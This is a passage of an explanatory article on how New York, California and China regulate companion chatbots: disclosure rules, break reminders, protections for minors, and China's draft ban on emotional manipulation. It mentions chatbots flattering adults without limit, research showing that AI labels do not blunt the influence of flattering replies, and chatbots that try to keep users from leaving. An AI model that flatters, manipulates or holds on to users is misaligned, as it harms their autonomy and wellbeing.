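Lawmakers have concentrated on companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires companies to tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours while it continues, that they are not talking to a person. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

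California's law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. A company must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. People harmed by a violation can sue. An early version of the bill would also have banned unpredictable rewards that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed the ban before the bill passed.

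Both laws therefore allow a chatbot to flatter adults without limit, provided they know it is a machine. Knowing this may not protect them much, since labeling replies as AI-generated did not weaken the replies' influence in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

China's internet regulator went further in draft measures on human-like AI services, proposed in December 2025. The draft barred companies from manipulating users' emotions or designing a service to replace their social lives or make them dependent, and required a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. Inspectors would struggle to distinguish sympathy from emotional manipulation. The requirement that a companion service let users leave when they ask is easier to enforce, because a regulator could say goodbye to the chatbot and see whether it tries to keep the conversation going.
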